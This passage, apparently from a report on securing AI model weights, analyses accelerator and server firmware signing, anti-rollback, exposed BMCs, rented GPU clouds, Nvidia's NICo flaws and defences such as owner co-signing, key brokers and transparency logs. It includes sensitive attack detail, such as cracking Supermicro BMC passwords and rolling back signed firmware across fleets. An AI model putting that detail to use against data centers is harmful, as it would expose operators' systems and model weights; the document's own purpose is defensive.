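Doing step 4 too early can keep a server from starting. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX 6 Family Firmware Release Notes* announces the switch to the 2023 certificate in firmware xx.47.1026 and warns that updated ConnectX and BlueField cards need it for Secure Boot. If the host doesn't trust the certificate, it won't load the card's option ROM while Secure Boot is on, so booting over the network might fail. NVIDIA's July notes for the DGX H100 mention the new KEK but not the certificate for option ROMs,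 so an operator should check that the allowed list includes that certificate before updating the cards.

None of these steps removes the 2011 certificate. If a thief had its private key, hosts that ignore the certificate's expiry date might accept any option ROM the thief signed. Microsoft could put the certificate on the disallowed list, but that would also block every older card that depends on it.

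### Updating 10,000 servers

Even a well-designed revocation takes time to reach a large fleet. As an illustration, suppose that an operator has 10,000 servers and must remove a stolen key from all of them. The operator updates 2% at a time so that the other servers can keep working, and each batch takes two hours:

- *10,000 × 0.02 = 200* servers in each batch
- *10,000 ÷ 200 = 50* batches
- *50 × 2 = 100* hours

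Two hours is a reasonable assumption for updating the firmware on a DGX H100. The motherboard tray takes 85 minutes and the GPU tray about 11, which leaves about 24 minutes to move work off the servers, restart them and test them.

The whole job takes just over four days, and a server's update is complete after 51 hours on average. Until a server is updated, it accepts firmware signed with the stolen key. Real rollouts can take weeks, as Meta's did even with automation.

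Now suppose that 50 servers, or 0.5%, miss the update because they are broken, disconnected or switched off. They still accept the old key when they return to service. If an intruder then gained control of 100 servers at random, the chance of getting at least one of those 50 would be about 39%:

*1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39*

An intruder who could read firmware versions across the network could look for outdated servers instead of relying on chance. One server with a full copy of the weights is enough, so a stolen key keeps much of its value even after the operator has updated 99.5% of the fleet. Spare cards are also a risk because they keep the firmware and keys they had when they went into storage.

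The operator can reduce this danger by keeping returning servers off the main network and giving them no weights until attestation confirms the update. This works only if the device reports its firmware reliably, and a device already running the thief's firmware may not.

### When an operator needs the old version

Operators sometimes have good reasons to install older firmware. Nvidia's DGX OS 5.0 included an updater that installed firmware 12.28.2040 on ConnectX-4 cards instead of the recommended, older 12.28.2006. The corrected updater wouldn't replace newer firmware with older firmware. Nvidia's *Downgrading ConnectX Firmware* explains how to force the downgrade. If the cards had strictly blocked older versions, those customers would have had to wait for a new release.

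Version 1.6.0 of the HGX Hopper firmware had a known fault that could make a GPU lose its internal connection to the server during startup when the server used Protected PCIe, one of Nvidia's confidential computing modes. Nvidia recommends version 1.7.0 for that mode, but a Secure AI customer who has already installed 1.8.0 has no supported way to go back to 1.7.0.

Each firmware release for Intel's network cards has a security revision number. The card's owner can choose to make the current number the permanent minimum, which blocks releases with lower numbers. Intel warns owners to do this only if they are certain they won't need an earlier version. The DGX H100 contains an Intel E810 card, so some AI operators may face this choice.

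Meta's fbnic network card raises its minimum firmware version automatically. Trager (2025) explains in a mailing-list post, in *eth*, that the card's firmware first rejects any update below the minimum stored in its one-time memory. If an update is meant to raise the minimum, the card confirms that the new firmware can boot before making the change. Meta can also stop the process if necessary. Jacob Keller, who had worked on minimum versions for Intel's E810, wrote in the same discussion that Intel's approach caused problems for attestation because raising the minimum was a separate, optional step after installing the firmware.

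Meta's approach leaves fewer cards open to downgrades, but a successful boot is a limited test. The bug that made Meta's NIC write to the wrong memory appeared only under load, so a card could have booted successfully and still corrupted data. For most operators, it seems wiser to trial the new firmware for a few days or weeks before raising the minimum version, unless attackers are already exploiting the old firmware. The operator would need to track which machines are still in the trial, since an intruder could return them to the old, flawed firmware.

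An attacker could also abuse anti-rollback by raising the minimum version above any the vendor has released, which would make the device reject all genuine firmware. DRIVE chips can guard against this by locking their fuses before the main operating system starts.

Nvidia's eRoTs make it harder to roll back firmware quickly, even when no version block prevents it. Within a few minutes of a successful update, the new version also overwrites the spare copy of the old firmware. To roll back, the operator has to find the old file and install it again.

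Strict anti-rollback is most dangerous to an operator when the vendor's own update is harmful. Suppose release 20 raises the minimum allowed version to 20, and researchers later find a backdoor in that release. The operator can't return to release 19, even if it was clean. The operator can only switch the machines off or keep running release 20 until the same signer issues release 21.

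## Who decides which firmware a rented accelerator runs?

On a rented machine, the provider picks a firmware version and installs it, and the customer may notice only a restart. The customer usually can't refuse a release it doesn't trust, whereas a company that owns its servers can. The vendor signs the firmware in both cases.

| Arrangement | Who picks the version | Who can install it | Who can refuse or delay it | What the customer can observe |
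|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned servers | The owner, from the vendor's releases | Anyone with administrator access to the BMC or the host | The owner | Firmware versions, update logs and attestation reports |
| Rented whole machine | The provider, except for firmware that comes with the customer's driver | The provider, and the customer if the provider hasn't blocked updates from the host | The provider | Versions that software on the host reports, and attestation from some devices |
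| Rented virtual machine | The provider, with the same exception if the customer has a whole GPU | The provider, apart from what the customer's driver loads | The provider | Versions that the driver reports, and GPU attestation in confidential computing mode |
| Managed model service | The provider | The provider | The provider | The model's output, and firmware only if the service shares attestation reports |

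The last two rows are mostly inferences from who administers the host. A contract could give a customer more say than the table shows, for example by requiring advance notice of updates.

The exception for drivers exists because the GSP firmware comes with Nvidia's driver. A customer who rents a virtual machine with a dedicated GPU installs the driver and therefore chooses the GSP firmware version. The VBIOS, by contrast, stays in flash memory on the GPU board from one customer to the next. If the provider divides a GPU among several customers, the provider runs the main driver on the host and chooses both the GSP firmware and the VBIOS.

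### Updating a DGX H100

Installing firmware on Nvidia's own AI server takes very little. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, an administrator needs a firmware package from Nvidia's support portal, an update tool, and the BMC's network address, user name and password. The sample commands use "admin" for both the user name and the password. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* sets out the procedure:

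1. The administrator stops all work on the GPUs. Even running Nvidia's monitoring command can prevent the VBIOS update.
2. The update tool compares the installed versions with those in the package.
3. The administrator updates the BMC and restarts it.
4. One command sends the motherboard package to the BMC, which updates the system firmware, the eRoT, the power supplies, the programmable logic, and the PCIe switches and retimers.
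5. Another command does the same for the GPU tray. It updates the VBIOS, the NVSwitch chips, the eRoTs and the programmable logic in parallel.
6. The administrator confirms that the copy to the spare flash memory has finished, then turns the server off and on.
7. For the eRoTs and programmable logic, the administrator also has to cut the power at the wall for five to six minutes.

An administrator with many servers can list them in a file and update them all with the same tool. An intruder with the BMC password could do that too, though new eRoT firmware wouldn't start running until someone cut the power. Some data centers can cut the power remotely, through networked power strips.

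Updating the network cards doesn't require the BMC password. An administrator of the host's operating system can run a program on the host, type "Y" once, and update all eight ConnectX-7 devices that connect the server to its cluster. NVIDIA's sample output includes "secure boot enabled" in each card's description, which suggests that these cards check their firmware at startup as well as during updates.

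Someone can change a machine's firmware through the baseboard management controller (BMC) or through the host. A provider can keep the BMC to itself, but a customer who rents the whole machine normally has full control of the host's operating system. To keep that customer from changing the network card's firmware, the provider has to restrict the card itself.

The host may also provide access to the BMC. In NVIDIA's instructions, an administrator restarts the BMC by running a command on the server, without a BMC address or password. Tools of this kind can often add BMC accounts too, so a provider that rents out whole machines has to block that local connection or limit the commands it accepts.

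### Why a signature doesn't limit the installer

The result of a signature check depends only on the image, the signature and the vendor's public key, so a validly signed image passes regardless of who delivered it, when, or whether the machine's owner agreed. If an operator has approved version 12 and an intruder sends version 9, a signed version with a known vulnerability, the device installs version 9 unless it has a separate rule against old versions.

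The order in which an operator installs genuine updates can also matter. On the DGX H100, an operator running one of two early releases has to install version 1.1.3 before 24.09.1 to get all the critical security changes. An operator who skips 1.1.3 has to reset the machine to its factory settings. Each of these versions has a valid signature, but the signature doesn't specify the installation order.

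The unwanted version can also be a newer one, as when a provider updates a machine after the customer has spent weeks testing a model on the previous release. The signature gives the customer no way to object. In practice, passwords, network separation and the provider's own rules limit who can install which firmware.

An update can also depend on access to the server's setup menu. For the H100 eRoT update that Secure Boot blocks on the PowerEdge XE8640, Dell tells the administrator to turn Secure Boot off in that menu, install the update, and turn Secure Boot back on. While Secure Boot is off, the host would start code that it would otherwise reject, and this continues if the administrator forgets the last step.

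On a rented XE8640, the obstacle protects the provider. Unless the provider shares the setup menu password, even a customer with full control of the operating system can't easily run the installer.

### How hard it is to get into a BMC

The update procedure is only as safe as the BMC's login. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out a value computed from an account's password without requiring a login. The weakness is in IPMI 2.0, a remote management protocol, and has been publicly known since 2013.

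An attacker who has this value can guess passwords on their own computers without causing failed logins on the BMC. The attacker still needs a valid user name, as NVIDIA's offensive security team noted when it tested the same weakness. On Supermicro servers, the factory user name is always ADMIN.

Supermicro gives each server its own factory password of exactly ten capital letters, which allows 26^10, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, which works out to almost 5 billion guesses per second per GPU. Some passwords on HPE servers were much weaker, and Lava's test machine needed 32 seconds to crack them.

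Lava also tested two servers at an American company that rents out whole GPU machines and whose policy allows such tests. The researchers recovered both BMC passwords, the kind of login that a BMC update requires. They stopped there, without trying to install firmware, and reported the problem the same day. The provider then closed off the access.

Keeping BMCs off the internet gives limited protection, because many are easy to access from internal networks. In August 2026, HD Moore of the network security company runZero presented 123 vulnerabilities in remote management equipment from eight vendors. According to Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind*, about 12% of the BMCs on the internal networks runZero had sampled were already accessible without cracking a password. Moore's new flaws raised that share to about one in three. Some of the devices he found have a web login that requires no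 password and control servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

In September, runZero published details of flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware project that several server makers use. The flaws let an attacker bypass the login or gain extra privileges, and *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) rates them as critical. runZero sells tools for finding exposed devices, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

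### What one customer can leave for the next

A provider that rents out whole machines has a further problem, because each customer may have been able to change the firmware before returning the server. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, tested this on IBM's SoftLayer cloud and published the results in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne.

Eclypsium rented a server from IBM with a Supermicro BMC and noted the server's serial number. The researchers flipped a single bit in a comment in the BMC's firmware, a harmless change they could recognize later, and added a BMC user account. They returned the server and then rented machines until they got the same one again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware was still there. The BMC's logs and main password were also unchanged.

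IBM replied that it would now rewrite every BMC with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC reported that its firmware was up to date. It would also erase the logs and create new passwords. IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium considered it critical.

The test showed that a provider could wipe the disks, reinstall the operating system and still pass on firmware that a previous customer had modified. It didn't involve a GPU server, and the only modification was to a comment, so it didn't demonstrate an attack. IBM's remedy could also fail if the BMC's own firmware carries out the rewrite, because hostile firmware could fake the installation.

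Eclypsium has since worked with Nvidia on AI servers. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes their joint demonstration, which showed that compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning while traditional security tools detected nothing.

### What the largest cloud companies describe

A 2022 Amazon Web Services (AWS) white paper describes how the company controls firmware with the Nitro System, the custom hardware in its servers. A separate controller card manages the firmware of the server's other parts. A security chip on the motherboard sits between the main processor and the flash memory that holds firmware, and blocks attempts to change that firmware. The chip matters most when a customer rents a whole machine, because AWS then has no software of its own on the main processor to stop the customer from changing firmware.

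Oracle's published security design addresses the problem that Cloudborne exposed. A root-of-trust card in each server turns the host off and on and reinstalls its firmware before a new customer gets the machine. Because the card is separate hardware, it doesn't have to rely on firmware the last customer left behind.

Microsoft's Azure documentation describes Project Cerberus, a security chip that checks a component's firmware before it starts and controls later writes to the component's flash memory. The threats Microsoft lists include malicious Microsoft administrators and customers who break out of their virtual machines. Google's infrastructure overview describes signatures on the BMC firmware, system firmware, boot loader and operating system. Google can check these signatures at each startup or update, beginning from a hardware root of trust.

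AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review some of its claims, and NCC reported its findings in 2023. One claim was that servers run only tested software from an authorized deployment service, and that no employee can install code on them directly. NCC found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims. The report is useful evidence about AWS's own staff, but NCC reviewed the architecture and focused mainly on access to customer data rather than GPU firmware.

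Microsoft has given the Cerberus design to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Outsiders can study the design there, but they can't see how Microsoft has set it up in Azure. The Google and Oracle descriptions come from the companies themselves.

These accounts focus on the motherboard and the BMC. A GPU board has its own flash memory and roots of trust, which a customer with direct access to the GPU can reach much more easily. The GPU's signature check keeps that customer from installing altered firmware. To prevent the installation of an older Nvidia release, either the GPU must block old versions or the provider must cut off access to the flash.

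### What a customer can see from inside a rented server

Customers of specialist GPU clouds can often read at least some firmware versions, because they run their own monitoring software on the machines. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava found 12,096 servers whose monitoring software inadvertently exposed the models and firmware versions of their Nvidia network adapters on the public internet. Some also exposed BIOS details.

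Customers of several providers, including Voltage Park, Lambda, Northern Data and DigitalOcean, had exposed such pages. Voltage Park confirmed that customers had installed most of the exposed monitoring programs on its machines. A customer could therefore record the versions every day and notice when a provider changed them.

The customer has to keep these pages private because an intruder could also use them to find servers that still have old firmware. Hostile firmware could also report a false version. GPU attestation is harder to fake, but it doesn't cover the BMC, where the provider has the most control and the customer usually has no login.

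### Nvidia's software for running rented machines

Nvidia offers providers a program that does most of this work. Nvidia's *What is NICo?* describes Nvidia Infrastructure Controller, or NICo, as open-source software for companies that rent out whole machines, including Nvidia's cloud partners. NICo finds new servers, installs their firmware, separates customers' networks and cleans each machine between customers. It also manages each device's BMC and system firmware passwords. Customers can open a server's text console through NICo without their own BMC login.

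The first design principle NVIDIA lists for NICo is that "the machine is untrustworthy." NICo therefore enforces network separation on a BlueField card, out of reach of the customer's operating system. But a new BlueField card trusts its host. NVIDIA's *NIC Mode Installation* describes an optional step that closes RShim, the host's direct management connection to the card. If a provider skips this step on a rented machine, the customer could have a way into the card that is supposed to isolate them.

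The provider chooses firmware by writing a baseline, a list of known versions for each component with one marked as the default. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*, NICo compares every machine with this list. It can update a new server before the first customer gets it, and later updates happen in maintenance windows the provider sets. NICo doesn't assign a machine to anyone during an update.

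By default, NICo doesn't update host firmware automatically, and someone has to mark a machine before NICo applies an update. But it can automatically start an update of BlueField network firmware if the version isn't on the accepted list. NICo's secure boot process for setting up BlueField cards is off by default.

Customers can't order firmware updates for racks or trays through NICo's programming interface, because these requests require a provider administrator's authorization. An administrator's request to update racks applies to every rack at the site unless it includes a filter. NVIDIA's notes for version 2.1 describe a safer option that updates the racks in phases, each covering a limited share of them.

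Version 2.1 also lets administrators add firmware to NICo's catalog while NICo is running, by giving a web address for the file and, optionally, a checksum. The checksum can reveal a damaged download, but it offers little protection against an intruder who can edit the catalog, because they can also change the checksum to match a different file. Keeping out altered firmware then depends on the signature check on each device.

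Version 2.1 also addresses part of the problem Eclypsium found at IBM. NICo can change a server's BMC and system firmware passwords while no customer is using it, so that a password one customer has learned won't work during the next rental.

### The September 2026 vulnerabilities

NICo is a valuable target because it holds the BMC passwords for a whole site. On September 22, 2026, Nvidia published a bulletin on 14 vulnerabilities in it. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia rated one critical, five high and eight medium. The vulnerabilities affect versions 0 to 1.9, and Nvidia fixed them in version 2.0.

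The critical one, CVE-2026-65113, scores 9.8 out of 10, which usually means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without logging in. NICo contained hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written into the software itself, so anyone who finds one in one copy can try it on every other installation. The other flaws include a missing login check on an important function, faulty certificate checks, and ways to inject commands into the database or the operating system.

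It isn't established that any of these flaws let an attacker install firmware. Security NEXT's account of the bulletin lists the types of flaw but doesn't connect them to NICo's firmware functions. The effect depends on what the hard-coded credentials gave access to. An attacker could presumably have ordered updates across a site if they gave the rights of a provider administrator, but would have needed to find a way into the rest of NICo if they opened only a minor service.

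The first possibility has some support. Version 0.8 is in the affected range, and NVIDIA's notes for that version list firmware updates among the things administrators could do through its rack-level interface, so the vulnerable software could already install firmware.

An attacker who gained that power still couldn't make a GPU run altered code, because NICo doesn't hold Nvidia's signing keys. But the attacker could install old signed releases on any device that accepts them. NICo can also update Supermicro BMCs, whose signature check Binarly repeatedly bypassed. On an affected Supermicro server without the January 2026 fix, an attacker with NICo's BMC password could install modified BMC firmware without a signing key.

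Upgrading to version 2.0 takes more than installing a patch. For sites on the earliest versions, NVIDIA's instructions include backing up one of NICo's databases, stopping all changes to it and restoring it on a different system. Some providers may have put off the upgrade. Their customers would have to ask which version of NICo manages their rented servers, because the servers' own monitoring tools aren't built to show it.

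## How can an operator depend less on a single signer?

Nvidia keeps the power to sign firmware for the GPUs it sells. With current hardware, an operator that buys them can still withhold model weights from firmware it hasn't approved, and can make it hard for any firmware to send the weights out of the building. Other measures would give the owner or outside parties a say in which firmware the chip accepts, but most of those depend on the chip's designers.

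The table shows which of the four failures each measure addresses: theft of the signing key, misuse of the signing service, a harmful release by the vendor, and a faulty signature check on the device.

| Measure | Failures it addresses | Main cost | Available for current accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner co-signing | Theft and misuse; harmful releases if the owner notices the harm | The owner must guard a key and sign every update | In open specifications; not documented for Nvidia's GPUs |
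| Operator approval before key release | Theft and misuse; some faulty checks; harmful releases if the operator notices the harm | Testing, a key service and possible outages | Yes, with confidential computing |
| Public log of firmware | Theft, misuse and secret images, if something refuses unlogged firmware | Vendors and verifiers must support it | Only in improvised form |
| Independent review | Harmful or faulty code, and tampering during the build if reviewers rebuild the image | Fees and the vendor's cooperation | Depends on the vendor |
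| Several independent signers | Theft, misuse and harmful releases | New hardware and slower patches | No |
| Waiting before installing | Harmful releases that someone exposes in time | Known flaws stay open | Yes |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Copying of the weights after any of the four | Less capacity for legitimate data | Yes |

### A second signature from the owner

Under owner co-signing, a device runs a firmware image only if both the vendor and the device's owner have signed it. Someone who stole the vendor's key would also need the owner's key, and the vendor couldn't change the firmware without the owner's consent.

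Requiring both signatures is very different from accepting either one. Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 2% chance of getting the vendor's key and a 5% chance of getting the owner's, and that the two thefts are independent. The chance that the thief can get firmware past the signature check is:

- *0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001*, or 0.1%, if the device requires both signatures
- *1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069*, or 6.9%, if either signature is enough

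Nvidia's ConnectX network cards accept a firmware image that matches any one of the keys on the card's list. A customer who adds a key beside Nvidia's can sign firmware, but thieves then have another key to steal. Replacing Nvidia's keys avoids that risk but leaves the customer as the only signer.

The most relevant specification for accelerators is Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust inside a data center chip. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the manufacturer should be able to vouch for the firmware, while the owner makes sure the device applies only authorized updates. A device can do this by checking two signatures of equal standing. CHIPS Alliance also describes a boot ROM that checks the vendor's public keys against a hash in the chip's fuses, much as BlueField's does.

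Caliptra is meant for GPUs and NICs, among other devices, but that doesn't show that any accelerator on sale uses it. A buyer would also need to know which form of Caliptra a chip contains. The core design measures the chip's other firmware, while separate hardware handles updates. The larger Caliptra Subsystem, added in version 2.0 in July 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2024), can authenticate updates itself.

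OpenTitan, another open design for a root-of-trust chip, divides signing by boot stage. The chip's creator signs an early program called ROM_EXT, which then checks the next stage against the owner's keys, according to documentation hosted by Open Se Cura. The owner signs the boot loader and the kernel, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*. This gives the owner control over the later stages, but the creator can still replace ROM_EXT without the owner's approval, and a hostile ROM_EXT could presumably skip the check on the owner's signature. Owner keys also need an endorsement from either the creator or the current owner, so someone who steals the creator's key might be able to endorse a new owner.

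Co-signing has drawbacks even where the hardware supports it. The owner needs an HSM, people to approve each image and a safe backup of the key, because an owner who loses the key can't install security fixes. If the firmware is closed, the owner can't read the code it signs, so a harmful vendor release would get both signatures unless the owner's tests revealed the problem.

A second signature also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Supermicro's BMCs, because an owner's signature on the original image would have been valid for the altered one too.

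### Approving firmware before it gets the weights

An operator can get much of the benefit of co-signing without changing the chip. The operator encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a service that releases it only to machines whose attestation reports match an approved list. The GPU still runs any firmware Nvidia has signed, but a machine running unapproved firmware can't decrypt the weights.

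Suppose that an operator's GPUs run version 12, and Nvidia releases version 13 on a Monday. The operator could handle the update like this:

1. An engineer downloads version 13, checks Nvidia's signature and saves a copy of the file with its hash.
2. The operator installs it on a few test servers, on a separate network, with a model that isn't secret. For a week, staff watch for faults, unexpected traffic and changed settings.
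3. The operator collects attestation reports from the test servers and compares their measurements with Nvidia's reference values. It could also ask other customers whether theirs match.
4. Two people approve the measurements, and the key broker adds them to its list. Version 12 stays on the list for now.
5. Staff confirm that the broker gives a key to a server with version 13 and refuses one to a server with unapproved firmware or with debugging switched on.
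6. The operator updates the fleet in batches. Each server restarts, proves which version it is running and receives the key.
7. Once every server has version 13, the operator removes version 12 from the list.

The order of the steps matters because if the operator updated the fleet before step 4, every updated server would restart without access to the model. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to update their reference values after a firmware change and before releasing production keys.

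Suppose that on Thursday, halfway through the trial, NVIDIA announces that attackers are exploiting a flaw in version 12. The operator can stop releasing keys to version 12, a step NVIDIA calls emergency disablement. For operators who use Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires a record of who took that step, why, what it affected and how recovery gets approved.

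Emergency disablement doesn't remove the weights from servers that have already loaded them. The operator has to shut down or isolate those servers, starting with the ones attackers can reach most easily. It can then cut the remaining trial from days to a few hours, approve version 13 and finish the full tests during the rollout. Shortening the trial is risky, because an attacker inside the vendor would have good reason to hide hostile code in an urgent patch, which operators test least.

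Operator approval protects well against a stolen signing key, because the thief's image has measurements that nobody approved. It still has the usual limits of attestation, since the vendor certifies the GPU's identity and a GPU report doesn't cover the BMC or the network card. An intruder who can edit the approved list can also approve their own firmware, so the operator should require two people to approve each change and run the key broker on machines that don't depend on the same vendor's firmware.

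On rented servers, this arrangement can let a customer who controls the key broker refuse to release the key if the provider installs version 13 without notice. The update still goes ahead, but the customer's model stays offline until the customer approves the new version or moves elsewhere.

### Public logs of released firmware

A vendor could attack one customer by signing a special firmware image and sending it only to them. A transparency log is meant to make this harder. It is a public list, so anyone can see what is added, and entries can't be removed without detection.

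The log hashes each firmware entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. Changing any old entry changes that final value. To prove that an image is in the log, the vendor supplies the neighboring hash at each step from the image's entry to the final value. For a log with 1,024 releases, a proof needs 10 hashes, since *2^10 = 1,024*. With SHA-384, they take up 480 bytes, which would easily fit in a firmware file.

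Publishing the log achieves little unless something prevents unlogged images from running. The vendor could sign a secret image for one target and leave it out of the log. The GPU would still run the image because the signature is valid, and other customers checking the log would find only ordinary releases, with no sign that one was missing.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that anyone can prove a company signed an update by producing the signature, but proving that it didn't sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key.

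If the GPU or the key broker refuses unlogged images, nobody needs that proof. The vendor may still sign a secret image, but it must log the image before using it against the target, and other people can then see an entry that matches no public release. If only the key broker enforces the rule, the customer's GPU still runs an unlogged image, but without the weights.

The vendor could try to hide a targeted release by showing the target a separate version of the log. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing the log's final value, and the customer's verifier can require several of their signatures. Someone also has to read the log and investigate odd entries. Even then, the log wouldn't reveal harmful code in a release that went to everyone.

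Customers could compare the reference values Nvidia publishes and have their key brokers reject any measurement that other customers hadn't seen. This would be a rough substitute for a log, but it would depend on customers cooperating and on Nvidia continuing to publish the values.

### Rebuilding and reviewing the code

A log shows that a firmware image exists, but someone still has to find out what the image does. If the source code is available and the build is reproducible, independent people can compile the source and get the same bytes as the vendor, apart from the signature. If the bytes differ, an intruder may have altered the image on the build server. Reviewers still have to check the source for backdoors, because matching bytes show only that the image came from that source.

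Outsiders can do this kind of checking on Caliptra because its firmware and logic design are open, but not on Nvidia's GPU firmware, which is closed. Nvidia could let a reviewer inspect the source and rebuild the image under a confidentiality agreement, but customers would then have to trust the reviewer.

The main program for such reviews is the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., which sets out a common way for approved companies to examine device firmware. According to NCC Group, one of the reviewers, a review begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how, and later reviews can cover only the changes in a new release. The vendor receives a confidential full report, and the public gets a signed short-form version (IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026)).

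S.A.F.E. reviews do not pass or fail a device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes S.O.L.I.D., a companion set of requirements published in January 2026 that includes rollback protection and quantum-resistant signatures for firmware. If a device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. The article promotes a review service from Keysight, a test equipment company. NCC Group and IOActive also sell reviews, so all three companies benefit if vendors join the program.

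It isn't clear which accelerator vendors take part. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* mentions GPUs and network controllers among the devices whose firmware needs this assurance, but that doesn't mean Nvidia or AMD has submitted any. Two confirmed reviews cover other parts of the server. AMI completed a review of MegaRAC Community Edition, its BMC firmware, in 2024, and NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's ROM and firmware. A buyer should ask a GPU maker for the short-form report and check that it covers the firmware version the buyer will run.

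### Dividing the power to update among several parties

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports, proposes flexHEGs, hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. Rival companies or countries might rely on this processor, so none of them should be able to change its code alone.

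Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The processor hashes the update, checks the signatures and counts at most one valid signature from each party. A change to the whole system might need more signatures than a change to one setting. An update could also change who may sign later ones.

A high threshold protects against stolen keys but makes urgent patches harder. Suppose that there are five parties, each with an 80% chance of approving a genuine patch within a day and a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief. If these events are independent, the results are:

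| Signatures required | Chance that a patch gets approved within a day | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Parties needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 23% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.00003% | 1 |

Requiring three of five signatures looks like a good compromise, but real parties aren't independent. Rival governments might withhold approval together during a dispute, which could be just when attackers are most active. A lower threshold for emergencies is one remedy, but an attacker with two stolen keys could then call a hostile update an emergency. It would be safer to let a small group switch off a vulnerable function but require the full number of signatures for new code.

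Petrie and Aarne also consider making operators install updates. The accelerator would need a new license every few months, and each license would specify the minimum firmware version allowed. However, whoever issues the licenses could shut the chips down by withholding them. As a possible safeguard, the proposal includes a basic version that nobody can revoke and that runs the accelerator at reduced speed. But if researchers found a flaw in that version, nobody could force operators to patch it.

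Operators can't buy this hardware now. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add it to leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Together, the two stages would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even then, the requirement for several signers would apply to the guarantee processor, and the GPU's own firmware would still need only its maker's signature unless the maker adopted the same requirement for it.

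### What RAND and the Security Level 5 draft ask for

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined five levels of protection for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The highest, Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. In March 2026 a task force of engineers and security specialists published a preliminary draft of requirements for Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

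Even against that opponent, the draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which they check with keys built in at the factory. It doesn't require a second signature from the owner. Thiergart and colleagues justify strict checks on the grounds that firmware implements all the other protections, so anyone who can change it can switch them off. That reasoning applies equally to the manufacturer, which can sign firmware that does so.

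It is surprising that the draft omits owner co-signing, because it focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues tell operators to write security features into their purchase contracts and raise them with chip makers before designs are final. Owner co-signing would have to be arranged the same way.

Other requirements reduce the risk from a signer indirectly:

- Operators test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, including whether they reject unsigned firmware. This can reveal a faulty signature check but not a harmful signed image.
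- The operator's own programs also need signatures before they run on an accelerator.
- Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.
- Operators diversify their suppliers where they can.

Using several suppliers protects secrets only if an attacker has to defeat more than one of them. When traffic is encrypted by two devices in turn, each from a different supplier, an attacker has to defeat both to read it. But if an operator puts the same weights on Nvidia and AMD accelerators, a hostile update signed by either company could expose them, even though the service is less likely to stop if one vendor fails.

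Two later RAND reports cover different levels of threat. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, and RAND expects operators to be able to introduce them in 6 to 12 months. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built Level 5 sites with fixed software, strict separation between systems, and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Because the software is fixed, operators have fewer updates to trust. RAND recommends these sites for uses such as national security and emergency response, but accepts that their restrictions make them unsuitable for many others.

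### Waiting or patching quickly

If an operator waits before installing a release, other people have time to find problems with it, but attackers can keep using any flaws the release fixes.

As an illustration, suppose that one release in 1,000 is harmful and that someone exposes each harmful release within 100 days, with every day equally likely. An extra day of waiting then saves the operator from a harmful release with probability:

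*(1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 100,000*

If both kinds of attack would do the same damage, waiting another day makes sense only if the chance that an intruder uses the old flaw that day is below 1 in 100,000. The chance is probably much higher for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting on machines they can reach, but it may be lower for one that requires administrator access to an isolated server.

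Nobody knows the real figures, and a well-hidden backdoor might take years to find, if anyone finds it. Waiting also works less well if every operator waits and nobody examines the new release.

A gradual rollout is a poor compromise if the main worry is theft. It limits how many servers a bad update can break, but a thief needs only one server with a full copy of the weights. While the fleet runs both the old and new versions, the weights are exposed to the flaws in each. Testing updates first on servers without the real weights avoids this. For most operators, a trial of about a week seems reasonable for routine releases, and a much shorter one for updates that fix flaws attackers can reach over the network.

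### Limiting what can leave

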